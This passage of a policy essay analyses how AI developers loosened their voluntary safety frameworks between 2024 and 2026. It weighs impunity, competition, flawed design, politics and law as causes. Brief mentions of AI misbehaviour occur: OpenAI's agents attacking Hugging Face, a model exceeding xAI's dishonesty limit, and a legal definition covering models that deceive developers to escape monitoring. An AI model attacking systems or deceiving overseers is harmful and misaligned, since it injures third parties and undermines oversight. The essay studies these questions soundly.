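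The finding that most changes were weakenings is therefore more reliable than the findings about silence. The lenient rate is especially fragile, since it fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64% and the share of weakenings from 77% to 75%. One coding rule also raises the share of weakenings, because it counts a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. Leaving out these 54 mixed changes lowers the share from 75% to 70%.

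Agreement among Claude models can't rule out a blind spot they all share. The models were also judging their own developer's policy alongside those of its competitors, although the results are not flattering to Anthropic. The person who settled the disputes had written the coding rules and knew the hypothesis. People with no stake in the result could address these problems by coding a sample, since the documents and codes are public.

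Stelling and colleagues used a different method and found some support for this. They scored the twelve frameworks, from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, and found that some revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They also point out that without a changelog, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has sensibly adapted its commitments or retreated from them.

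All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Weakening a promise that vague may change very little. The revisions that matter most are to promises specific enough to stop a company from doing something it wanted to do.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to keep them safe. It first loosened this promise in October 2024. Under the revised policy, if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime, and its chief executive and responsible scaling officer could approve temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of this change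 in Anthropic's account of the revision.

A narrower promise to pause remained in place until February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if a model in training became as capable as one that needed the stronger security standard, the company would pause training until that standard was in place. If temporary measures failed, Anthropic would withdraw a model from use or, if it could not secure the model against theft, delete its weights.

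Anthropic removed these promises in version 3.0. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

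If instead one careless competitor is as advanced as Anthropic, neither promise applies. Yet a pause would lose Anthropic the most business in this case, so a promise to pause would also affect its behavior the most.

The change was smaller than it looks, because a footnote in version 2.2 already covered that case. Under the footnote, if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, while acknowledging the risk and urging the US government to regulate. The new policy changed the default. Anthropic previously had to pause unless it decided to lower its requirements, but now it has no duty to pause unless one of the two situations arises.

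Other parts of the policy moved in the same direction. Version 2.2 required security against theft by foreign states for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.4 recommends that level of security for the industry, while Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects. Version 2.2 also required stronger security, and a written argument about the risk of misaligned goals, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The research threshold in version 3.4 is much higher. A model must be able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive price, or the pace of AI progress must double, probably because of automation. A separate section on misaligned systems covers some of the gap between the two thresholds.

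Anthropic also added requirements. It now has to publish a report every three to six months explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on safety, must both approve the report. Version 3.2 gave the trust power to demand an external review of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

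Anthropic also sets itself public safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. One was that by January 2027 it would find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. It reported reaching that goal in October 2026 (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). A nonbinding goal can apparently produce results, although Anthropic assessed its own progress.

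The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, cautiously welcomed the new policy. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worried that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The first point is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but a statement that a company may not stop is still weaker than a promise to stop.

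Anthropic then acted more strictly than its written policy required. Nine months after dropping the pause commitment, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

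Critics consider the waiting period far too short. Häggström (2026) called the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and Parekh notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The steps are voluntary, though Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic hopes to formalise them over time. He still calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. Until Anthropic writes the steps into its policy, it can drop them as easily as it adopted them. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a company always behaves worse after it loosens its written commitments.

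### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level of danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI announced this weakening in the changelog. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

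A clause like this builds conditional compliance into the rule, because the promise weakens when someone else behaves badly. If every leading developer had such a clause, one developer's careless release could lead all the others to loosen their safeguards without breaking their promises.

Several companies have moved in this direction. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision allowed the company to consider competitors' models when judging how much risk a release would add. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively.

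OpenAI's changelog listed twelve changes but left out at least two other weakenings. In the earlier framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The new one has only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation. Under a new footnote, models adapted from one below the High level, for example by further training, will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Outsiders who read only the changelog would have learned about the clause on rivals, which might never apply, but not about the change to who could examine OpenAI's models.

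Zhu's collection runs to the summer of 2026, and its newest Preparedness Framework is the 2025 version, so the clause seems to have lasted at least until that summer.

### Numbers that disappeared

xAI's limit on dishonesty was one of the few promises that anyone could check with a single number. In December 2025 its framework still required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK test. In June 2026 the company replaced this with a statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk and includes a margin of security. It published no explanation. If xAI released a model as dishonest as Grok Code Fast 1 today, critics would have no stated limit to compare its score with.

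In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a number from one of its danger thresholds. The earlier threshold covered any model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new one covers a model that "has been used" to speed up progress substantially compared with "historical rates". Without the example, it is harder to tell when a model has reached the threshold. Dropping "can" may matter more because, read literally, the old threshold applied as soon as a model *could* cause the acceleration, while the new one applies only after it has done so.

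DeepMind said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. In the same revision, it replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", and changed its commitment that arguments for a model's safety "will be updated" to say that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". Each edit is minor, but together they make it harder to say who must act and when.

### Revisions that made promises stronger

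By contrast, Google DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, strengthened ten existing commitments, weakened six and added eleven. Meta's revision that month added 57 commitments, a third of all the additions in the study, and strengthened 13 while weakening 11. xAI strengthened three of the four commitments it changed in December 2025. Anthropic's revision of October 2024 loosened the original pause promise but also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.

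Meta's revision also shows why the totals are a poor guide to what changed. The company had promised not to release a model that reached its "high" level of risk, but it changed the rule to "deploy with mitigations" and announced the change clearly. The new text still forbids release unless Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level and will withstand attack, so the commitment weakened less than that phrase suggests. But the test for releasing such a model is now whether the safeguards are good enough, rather than whether the model is dangerous, and Meta judges the safeguards itself.

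Meta had already narrowed its framework without issuing a new version. In March 2025 it replaced the file with one that covered only models more capable than any existing model. The earlier text had also covered models that matched the most capable ones. Meta could therefore release powerful models outside the framework as long as they only matched its competitors' best.

Where both the old and new wording are available, companies have mostly added duties to study and report risks and loosened the rules about when they must stop. These cases are few and were chosen deliberately, so the pattern may not hold for all 306 changes. If it does, it is evidence against the idea that companies weaken only minor commitments, because the core of the Seoul promise is a pledge not to develop or release a model whose risks a company can't control.

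### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reached a similar conclusion about that core, reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach certain red lines. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades leading developers twice a year. For the July edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June.

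| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment after the previous edition, but its overall grade stayed at C+, and its safety framework has the best grade of any company's. The grades describe how good a company's practices are at one moment, and a policy can get worse and still be better than everyone else's. The grades therefore can't be used to measure whether promises are eroding.

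One objection to the index is that its panel leans towards people who already think the companies are reckless. The panel has no obvious sceptic of catastrophic risk. One reviewer, David Krueger, initiated a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Another, Sneha Revanur, is the president of Encode, the advocacy group whose lawyer disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework. The Future of Life Institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and it states that the index is meant to put reputational pressure on companies.

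Other members are harder to classify. Sharon Li does technical research on reliable AI, and Robert Trager and Yi Zeng work on international governance. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether two or three harsh reviewers lowered the averages.

The objection is strongest against the absolute grades, since a more relaxed panel might have given Anthropic a B. It explains the ranking less well, because a panel that distrusts the whole industry would presumably mark every company down. It hardly affects the claim about pause pledges, which anyone can check against the documents, and Anthropic's own text confirms that claim. For OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the wording fits "weakened" better than "voided", since all three kept some conditions on releasing a dangerous model.

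## Did going unpunished cause the weakening?

AI developers have bent their safety promises without serious penalty and later loosened them, as we would expect if unpunished breaches erode norms. But over the same three years, these companies were also racing one another, learning which early promises they could not keep, and adjusting to a new US president and several new laws. Any of these could have weakened the promises even if regulators had punished every breach.

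If unpunished breaches caused the weakening, we would expect companies to weaken their commitments after they or their rivals break one without penalty. We would also expect companies to mention rivals' breaches at least sometimes when explaining a revision, breaches to grow, and commitments with real penalties to hold better than those without. The known breaches have not grown steadily, which counts against this explanation.

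### The order of events

| Date | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Revision | Anthropic loosens its original promise to pause |
| February 2025 | Breach | Several Seoul signatories miss the deadline for a framework, with no penalty |
| March 2025 | Disputed breach | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, with no penalty |
| April 2025 | Revision | OpenAI adds its clause on rivals' conduct |
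| August 2025 | Disputed breach | xAI releases a model over its own limit on dishonesty, with no penalty |
| September 2025 | Revision | Google DeepMind lets itself consider rivals' models when judging risk |
| December 2025 | Revision | xAI mostly tightens its framework and keeps the limit |
| February 2026 | Disputed breaches | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex and Google updates Deep Think, with no known penalty |
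| February 2026 | Revision | Anthropic drops its remaining general promise to pause |
| April 2026 | Revision | Google DeepMind mostly tightens its framework |
| June 2026 | Revision | xAI removes its limit on dishonesty |
| July 2026 | Accident | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and California later investigates and sues |

Every change that weakened or tightened a framework after February 2025 followed an unpunished breach by some company, because breaches had become so common that any change would. Google DeepMind's mostly stricter revision came two months after its own dispute over Deep Think, which ended without a known penalty. If impunity were the main influence, that revision should have loosened the framework.

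The best case for impunity as the cause is xAI, which released a model over its limit in August 2025, faced no penalty, and deleted the limit ten months later. However, xAI kept the limit when it revised its framework in December 2025, an obvious time to drop it if the August release had taught the company that the limit was pointless. The wording that eventually replaced the numerical limit includes "systemic risk acceptance criteria", the vocabulary of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so xAI may have been rewriting its framework to suit European regulators.

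Publication dates can also be misleading, because a revision may begin long before anyone outside the company sees it. OpenAI published its clause on rivals three weeks after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is probably too soon for the release to have caused the clause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it appeared. Google's late report and xAI's release over the limit both came after that, so they can't have prompted him to start, although they might have helped him persuade others at the company.

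Anthropic revised its policy even earlier, in October 2024, before any rival was known to have broken a safety framework. When it announced the revision, Anthropic disclosed that it had itself finished one set of tests three days late. The new policy allowed six months between full assessments instead of three. A small unpunished breach was thus followed by a looser rule, as the impunity explanation predicts. But Anthropic said it made the change because the old schedule had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. That is a reasonable complaint about the rule, and the sequence of events would be the same under either explanation.

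A timeline of so few companies can therefore rule out causes that came after a revision, but it can't show that impunity caused the revisions that followed it.

### The reasons companies gave

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for dropping the promise to pause. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company alone might be unable to put in place the safeguards for more dangerous models.

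Karnofsky, by contrast, says the revision was above all about learning from design flaws, and he denies that a recent loss of hope in regulation prompted it. He acknowledges that people at Anthropic tell different stories about what changed, but thinks his account and the company's are both honest.

TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Futurism quotes him as saying in the same interview that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models.

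OpenAI gave a more routine explanation for its April 2025 revision. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company credits lessons from its own testing and from outside experts. It also says it was improving models more often, so its tests had to keep up.

None of these explanations mentions a broken promise. Kaplan complained about how fast his competitors were moving, and a competitor can move fast without breaking a promise or ever having made one.

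We can learn little from a company's silence about its own breaches, since no company is likely to announce that it loosened a rule because it had got away with breaking it. But a rival's broken promise would have been a convenient excuse, and Anthropic was willing to blame its competitors for other things. Its failure to mention their breaches is some evidence that those breaches were not foremost in its thinking.

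One passage in Karnofsky's essay supports the idea that developers learn from seeing breaches go unpunished. Anthropic could have kept its old policy until it had to use the escape clause, which allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival raced ahead without safeguards. Karnofsky, who was most responsible for revising the policy, feared that nobody outside would react and that other developers would conclude that commitments "can be scrapped as soon as they're sufficiently inconvenient", so he preferred to revise it openly and early. It's not obvious that he succeeded in preventing this, since a rival that watched Anthropic drop the promise openly could have drawn much the same conclusion.

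### Promises that became more expensive

Competition can weaken a promise without changing what anyone believes about punishment. In the earlier example, an actor that was 90% sure of losing 10 units to punishment would not break a rule to gain 7. If fiercer competition raises the gain to 9.5, the expected payoff is 9.5 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.5, and the actor breaks the rule even though it is still 90% sure of punishment. To an outside observer, this looks the same as a breach by an actor that has stopped expecting punishment.

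The two explanations differ over which promises would weaken and when. If competition is responsible, we would expect companies to loosen the promises that would slow them down, and to do so as their models approach the point where those promises take effect. Anthropic's revision fits this well. According to Karnofsky, its leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would, within two years, cross thresholds that called for protection against hackers working for foreign states. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much.

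Critics foresaw this before most of the breaches happened. Gallagher quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and suppliers of computing power behind expensive models would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. By this reasoning, companies would drop a promise that became expensive if nobody enforced it, even if no earlier breach had gone unpunished.

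Gallagher, drawing on the Midas Project's records, wants independent standards and thinks California's fines are far too small to deter anyone. But she argues that Anthropic's policy failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone", which is mainly an argument about competition. In her account, weak enforcement matters because it lets rivals continue without similar rules. That is different from saying that Anthropic became bolder because it saw others go unpunished.

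Competition also helps explain why a company might loosen its own promises while asking for stricter laws. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen Senate Bill 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company worried about rivals would want a rule that bound them too, but one that was just taking advantage of going unpunished would have little reason to ask for it. But OpenAI also badly needed to look responsible that month, so the request is weak evidence of what it wanted.

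But competition doesn't fully determine what AI companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026, when competition was at least as intense as before.

### Promises that were badly designed

Anthropic's critics agree with Karnofsky that the company could not keep its security promise. A commenter under his essay says he told Anthropic employees for years that they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers, and that the company would change the requirement before it had to meet it. He recalls that they dismissed this. The company now quotes RAND research that concluded that the strongest level of security, against the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible". The promise was probably unrealistic, since even people who strongly disagree about the company's honesty agree that it could not be kept.

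The policy's vague tests were a second flaw. Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Nine months later, after a large trial with human participants, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk from biological weapons was high. The policy had assumed that a model would cross a clear line, that everyone would see the danger, and that governments would then act. Instead, Anthropic expected to spend a long time unable to prove either safety or danger.

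However, the old policy did say that the company should pause if it could not provide the safeguards in time. The requirement was impossible only for a company that intended to keep going. Karnofsky says he never thought it good for responsible developers to slow down alone while others would not. So the main "design flaw" in the promise was that keeping it would have let competitors get ahead, which makes bad design and competition very hard to separate as causes of the weakening.

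Zvi Mowshowitz, who criticises the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky helped METR develop the general idea in 2023, so he knows what its designers hoped for, but he is a less reliable witness to what Anthropic meant. The commenter says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If they believed it, the promise to pause was more than a drafting mistake.

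Design flaws also don't explain the overall direction of the changes very well. If early frameworks had contained ordinary mistakes, some promises would have been too weak and others too strong, and corrections would have gone both ways. Yet in Zhu's comparison, companies loosened existing promises about three times as often as they tightened them. The imbalance makes sense if the first drafts were deliberately ambitious, and Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious framework had he known how hard it would be to change. But OpenAI also weakened its promise to give outside researchers access to its models, even though it could have kept giving them access.

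### A new government in Washington

President Biden's administration negotiated the 2023 commitments while preparing its own rules. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and his administration emphasized competition with China much more. Companies may have made promises partly to shape or delay regulation, and promises are less useful for that once regulation looks unlikely.

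A developer could stop fearing regulators on the day of an election, even if it had never seen a breach go unpunished. The penalty it expects would fall, as it does when companies see others get away with breaches, but for a different reason.

The dates don't support a large role for Washington in starting the trend. Anthropic's revision of October 2024, before the presidential election, weakened 47 of the 57 existing commitments it changed, or 82%. The revisions Zhu traced from 2025 onwards weakened 183 of 249, or 73%. A single revision is a poor baseline, but this one shows that a company could loosen its framework heavily while the government still favoured regulation.

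The South Korean company Naver is another check because US policy affects it less directly. Its July 2026 revision weakened about the same share of the commitments it changed as the American companies' revisions did. But Naver competes with American developers, so the US government may have influenced it indirectly.

Anthropic names the political climate as one of its reasons, and a hostile government probably made its decision easier. Federal policy began to change again in June 2026, when the White House issued an order on advanced AI and its security. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the next day OpenAI published a proposal for a national framework that would write recent and pending state laws, including California's, into federal law. xAI removed its limit on dishonesty at the end of June, but a few weeks is too short for a new federal policy to show its effects.

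### Laws that encourage thinner promises

Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Thirteen days before Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. Two months later, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its voluntary policy.

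OpenAI also split its promises, writing a separate document for its legal obligations three months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking the California law by failing to follow its Preparedness Framework. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework included practices that went beyond legal requirements. If the accusation led to this split, OpenAI was reacting to the possibility of punishment, which is almost the opposite of going unpunished. But by the Midas Project's account, the new document also added an assessment of loss of control, so it was not simply thinner.

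Microsoft provides the clearest statement that law led a company to weaken a promise. Its changelog cites "regulatory obligations" as the reason for discussing improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six. The EU's code of practice allows at most twelve months between reviews, so Microsoft seems to have lowered its promise to the legal minimum.

Across all the frameworks, though, the effect looks small. Only 8 of the 230 weakenings that Zhu counted were moves to a companion document or a list of recommendations. Weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before Senate Bill 53 took effect and 72% afterwards. That share should have risen if the law were driving the trend, but Zhu warns that there are too few revisions to draw a conclusion about cause. Karnofsky's campaign began seven months before California passed the law, so the law can't have been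 his original motive.

### Do promises with penalties hold better?

Senate Bill 53 has not yet been a test of this prediction. OpenAI's disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing risk tiers arose while the law was in force, but no developer is known to have paid a fine under it. Companies may therefore reasonably treat its commitments as voluntary for now. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law also did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

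OpenAI's conduct after that attack is more informative. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as what it was monitoring. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training of this kind.

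OpenAI became more careful after it faced real consequences, as the impunity explanation would predict, but California's formal investigation in August followed the July attack too closely for anyone to separate their effects. OpenAI began restricting its systems immediately after the attack, before the investigation opened. On 7 August it also concluded that a forthcoming model might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. The attack and this finding gave it good reasons to slow down even if it expected no penalty.

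### Why the clause on rivals is not evidence of impunity

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals the day after it appeared. The clause is good evidence of conditional compliance, because the company says in advance that its strictness may depend on how others behave. But the clause depends on what rivals release, whether or not anybody punishes them.

OpenAI's ability to use the clause does not depend on whether a rival goes unpunished. If a rival released a model that can help make biological weapons and a court fined it into bankruptcy, OpenAI could still use the clause if copies of the model were circulating. If another rival published a safety report a month late and nobody objected, the clause would not allow OpenAI to change anything. The clause also doesn't require a broken promise, since a company that had never made any safety promise could trigger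 it.

OpenAI's stated reason for the clause is risk, not fairness or fear. Its *Preparedness Framework* argues that once someone else has released such a model, OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce the overall risk. The company may adjust them only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase that risk. Critics can doubt whether OpenAI would judge this fairly, but the reasoning does not depend on anyone having escaped punishment.

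Penalties could still reduce OpenAI's opportunities to use the clause by deterring other developers from releasing dangerous models without safeguards.

### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers could compare revisions and compliance before and after the first serious penalty against a developer, both at the punished company and at others that saw what happened. That penalty might be a fine under Senate Bill 53 or a judgment in California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

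If impunity has been driving the weakening, other developers should start keeping their promises better and loosen fewer of them, even though the penalty did nothing to slow their competitors. If competition is responsible, companies should go on loosening whatever would force them to stop, unless the expected penalty exceeds the business they would lose by stopping. If bad design is responsible, weakenings should become rarer once companies have replaced their earliest promises, whether or not anyone pays a fine. And if laws encourage companies to promise little, a penalty should lead them to promise even less in legally binding documents but follow what is left more carefully. The study would therefore have to measure both what companies promise and what they do.

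Anthropic and OpenAI are especially useful for this comparison because each now has both a binding document and a voluntary one. Each company has the same competitors and deals with the same federal government whichever document it is following. If a penalty improved compliance with the binding document but not the voluntary one, it would be hard to attribute the difference to competition or the federal government. Researchers would need to compare promises on similar subjects, since companies choose which promises to put in each document.

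State laws are of limited use for testing whether going unpunished caused the weakening. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, and economists often learn a lot by comparing places that adopt laws at different times. But a developer usually publishes one framework for the whole world, so its commitments don't vary by state. Companies that fall outside these laws would make a better comparison group, though few of them have published frameworks.

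The hardest problem is the small number of companies. Nine of the twelve revisions Zhu traced, or 75%, contained more weakenings than strengthenings. If seven companies each revised their frameworks once after the first penalty, researchers could be confident that something had changed only if two or fewer of the seven revisions were mostly weakenings. That would happen about 1% of the time at the old rate. Even if the penalty had halved the rate to 37.5%, the chance of such a clear result would be only 48%. Counting individual commitments would give a larger sample, but commitments in the same revision tend to change together, so they aren't independent evidence.

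Interviews and early drafts could make up for some of this by showing when a company decided on a change and which arguments its staff used. Without Karnofsky's essay, outsiders would have dated Anthropic's change of mind a year too late.

Researchers would also have to work quickly. In November 2026 California set out its next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If those standards take effect around the same time as the first penalty, the effects of the two will be very difficult to tell apart. The best time to record what every developer promises, and how well it keeps those promises, is before either happens.

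## How far does the comparison between states and companies hold?

States and AI companies both tend to break rules where it is unclear how the rules apply. Governments mostly seize land whose ownership is contested. China, for example, took disputed reefs in the South China Sea and built military bases on them, despite a tribunal's ruling that this was unlawful. AI companies mostly depart from their promises where it is unclear which models the promises cover, as when Google and xAI released models that they described as experimental or specialised.

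Violators in both groups also tend to deny that the rule covers their case, which at least acknowledges that the rule exists. In *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, Hathaway and Patrick (2025) observe that states breaking the UN Charter's ban on force usually appeal to the Charter itself, most often by claiming self-defence. Hathaway and Patrick take this as a sign that the law still influences governments, but they think such arguments also weaken its legitimacy over time.

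This erosion is probably a greater danger for AI promises than for the norm against conquest, because companies can reuse their excuses. India's argument about Goa applied to only a few Portuguese colonies, while an exemption for coding models could apply to every coding model that any developer releases.

The Charter's history supports this worry. Hathaway and Patrick consider the norm against conquest highly resilient, but they find that other governments have been more permissive about counterterrorism strikes and interventions to topple unfriendly regimes, and that powerful states have repeatedly exploited these gaps. All of these rules come from Article 2(4), but one difference is that self-defence can justify a strike and has not justified an annexation since 1970. Broad exceptions may therefore damage a rule more than unpunished breaches do. But powerful states have also had more use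 for air strikes than for extra land, so they had more reason to stretch the rules on strikes.

No single breach seems worth a fight, either. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), only the state's Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its safety framework, and he can win at most $1 million per violation. Suppose a case would cost his office $3 million in time and has a 50% chance of success. By the reasoning Maass applied to salami tactics, the Attorney General should sue only if winning would be worth more than $3 million / 0.5 = $6 million to the state. The fine covers at most a sixth of that, so he would have to expect the case to prevent many later breaches. A government deciding whether to fight for an islet faces the same kind of calculation.

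### Companies can rewrite their promises

Amending the UN Charter takes the agreement of two-thirds of its 193 members, or 129 states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. An AI company can usually change its framework with the approval of its own managers or board.

This means that norms decay differently in the two cases. The written ban on conquest became stricter between 1945 and 1970 even though seizures continued, whereas AI developers have loosened many of their promises without breaking them. Companies can also tighten a promise just as easily, as Google DeepMind did in April 2026. We should therefore expect their commitments to loosen and tighten faster than international law does.

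Senate Bill 53 restricts these changes very little. A large developer must comply with its framework, but it can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this would let a company loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model that the old rule prohibited on 2 March, and disclose the change on 31 March. The company would still have to publish a report with the model, summarising its risk assessments and how it had followed its framework, so an alert reader might notice the change sooner.

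### Skipped tests are harder to see than seized land

Seizing territory is generally harder to hide than breaking a safety commitment. The residents of a seized town know that soldiers have arrived, and satellites can photograph a new base on a reef, but outsiders usually can't tell whether a company ran an evaluation properly, or at all. Governments do try to hide their involvement, as Rwanda does when it denies its part in M23's advances, but a state that keeps the land has to maintain the lie for years. A skipped test may leave no visible trace once the model is on sale.

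Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The law's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who trains models and notices a missing test might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report that the company had broken the law.

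Through the learning mechanism, secrecy should make breaches spread more slowly between companies but make a company that gets away with them lose respect for the rule faster. A company that skips several minor tests without anyone noticing comes to think punishment less likely, but its rivals don't know it skipped them and expect punishment as much as before.

Watchdogs may partly reverse this by exposing breaches, so that violators can no longer count on secrecy. But if no penalty follows, rivals also learn that a company can be caught and suffer nothing worse than bad publicity.

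Poor visibility also limits what tougher penalties can achieve. If a regulator punishes 80% of the breaches it discovers but discovers only a third of them, a company's chance of punishment is about 27%. Among the young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix, differences in perceived risk below about 30% had no effect on behaviour. Companies may respond differently, but a regulator in this position would probably gain more from finding more breaches than from punishing the known ones more reliably, because punishing every breach it found would raise the chance only to 33%.

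### A skipped test has no obvious victim

A state that loses land protests, and may keep protesting for generations. Syria still claims the Golan Heights nearly sixty years after Israel captured them. Protest also has a legal purpose, because other states may treat a long silence as consent. If an AI company skips a test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, it slightly increases the danger to millions of people, most of whom never hear about it. None of them can show that the company has injured them.

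The lack of a victim should make decay faster, since nobody has a strong personal reason to respond. Watchdogs partly make up for this, but they can't sue under Senate Bill 53. Even having a victim doesn't guarantee a response. Hathaway and Patrick point out that states that use force openly argue for permissive readings of the law, while most other states stay quiet. Similarly, AI companies publicly explain why a rule did not cover their model, and their competitors rarely contradict them.

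Once AI agents attacked Hugging Face, there was a victim, and California opened an investigation within weeks. But according to Pho, the state concluded that the attack did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report under Senate Bill 53. This follows from the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

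Many serious accidents fall below these levels. The state may still learn about them from the victim or the press, but this law does not require the developer to report them.

### Borders settle with age, while safety promises get more expensive

Schultz found that neighbours become much less likely to start a new territorial dispute as their border ages. Safety frameworks, by contrast, seem to become harder to comply with over time, because they require more of developers each time a model crosses a danger threshold. They required little in 2023, when models were far from most of those thresholds.

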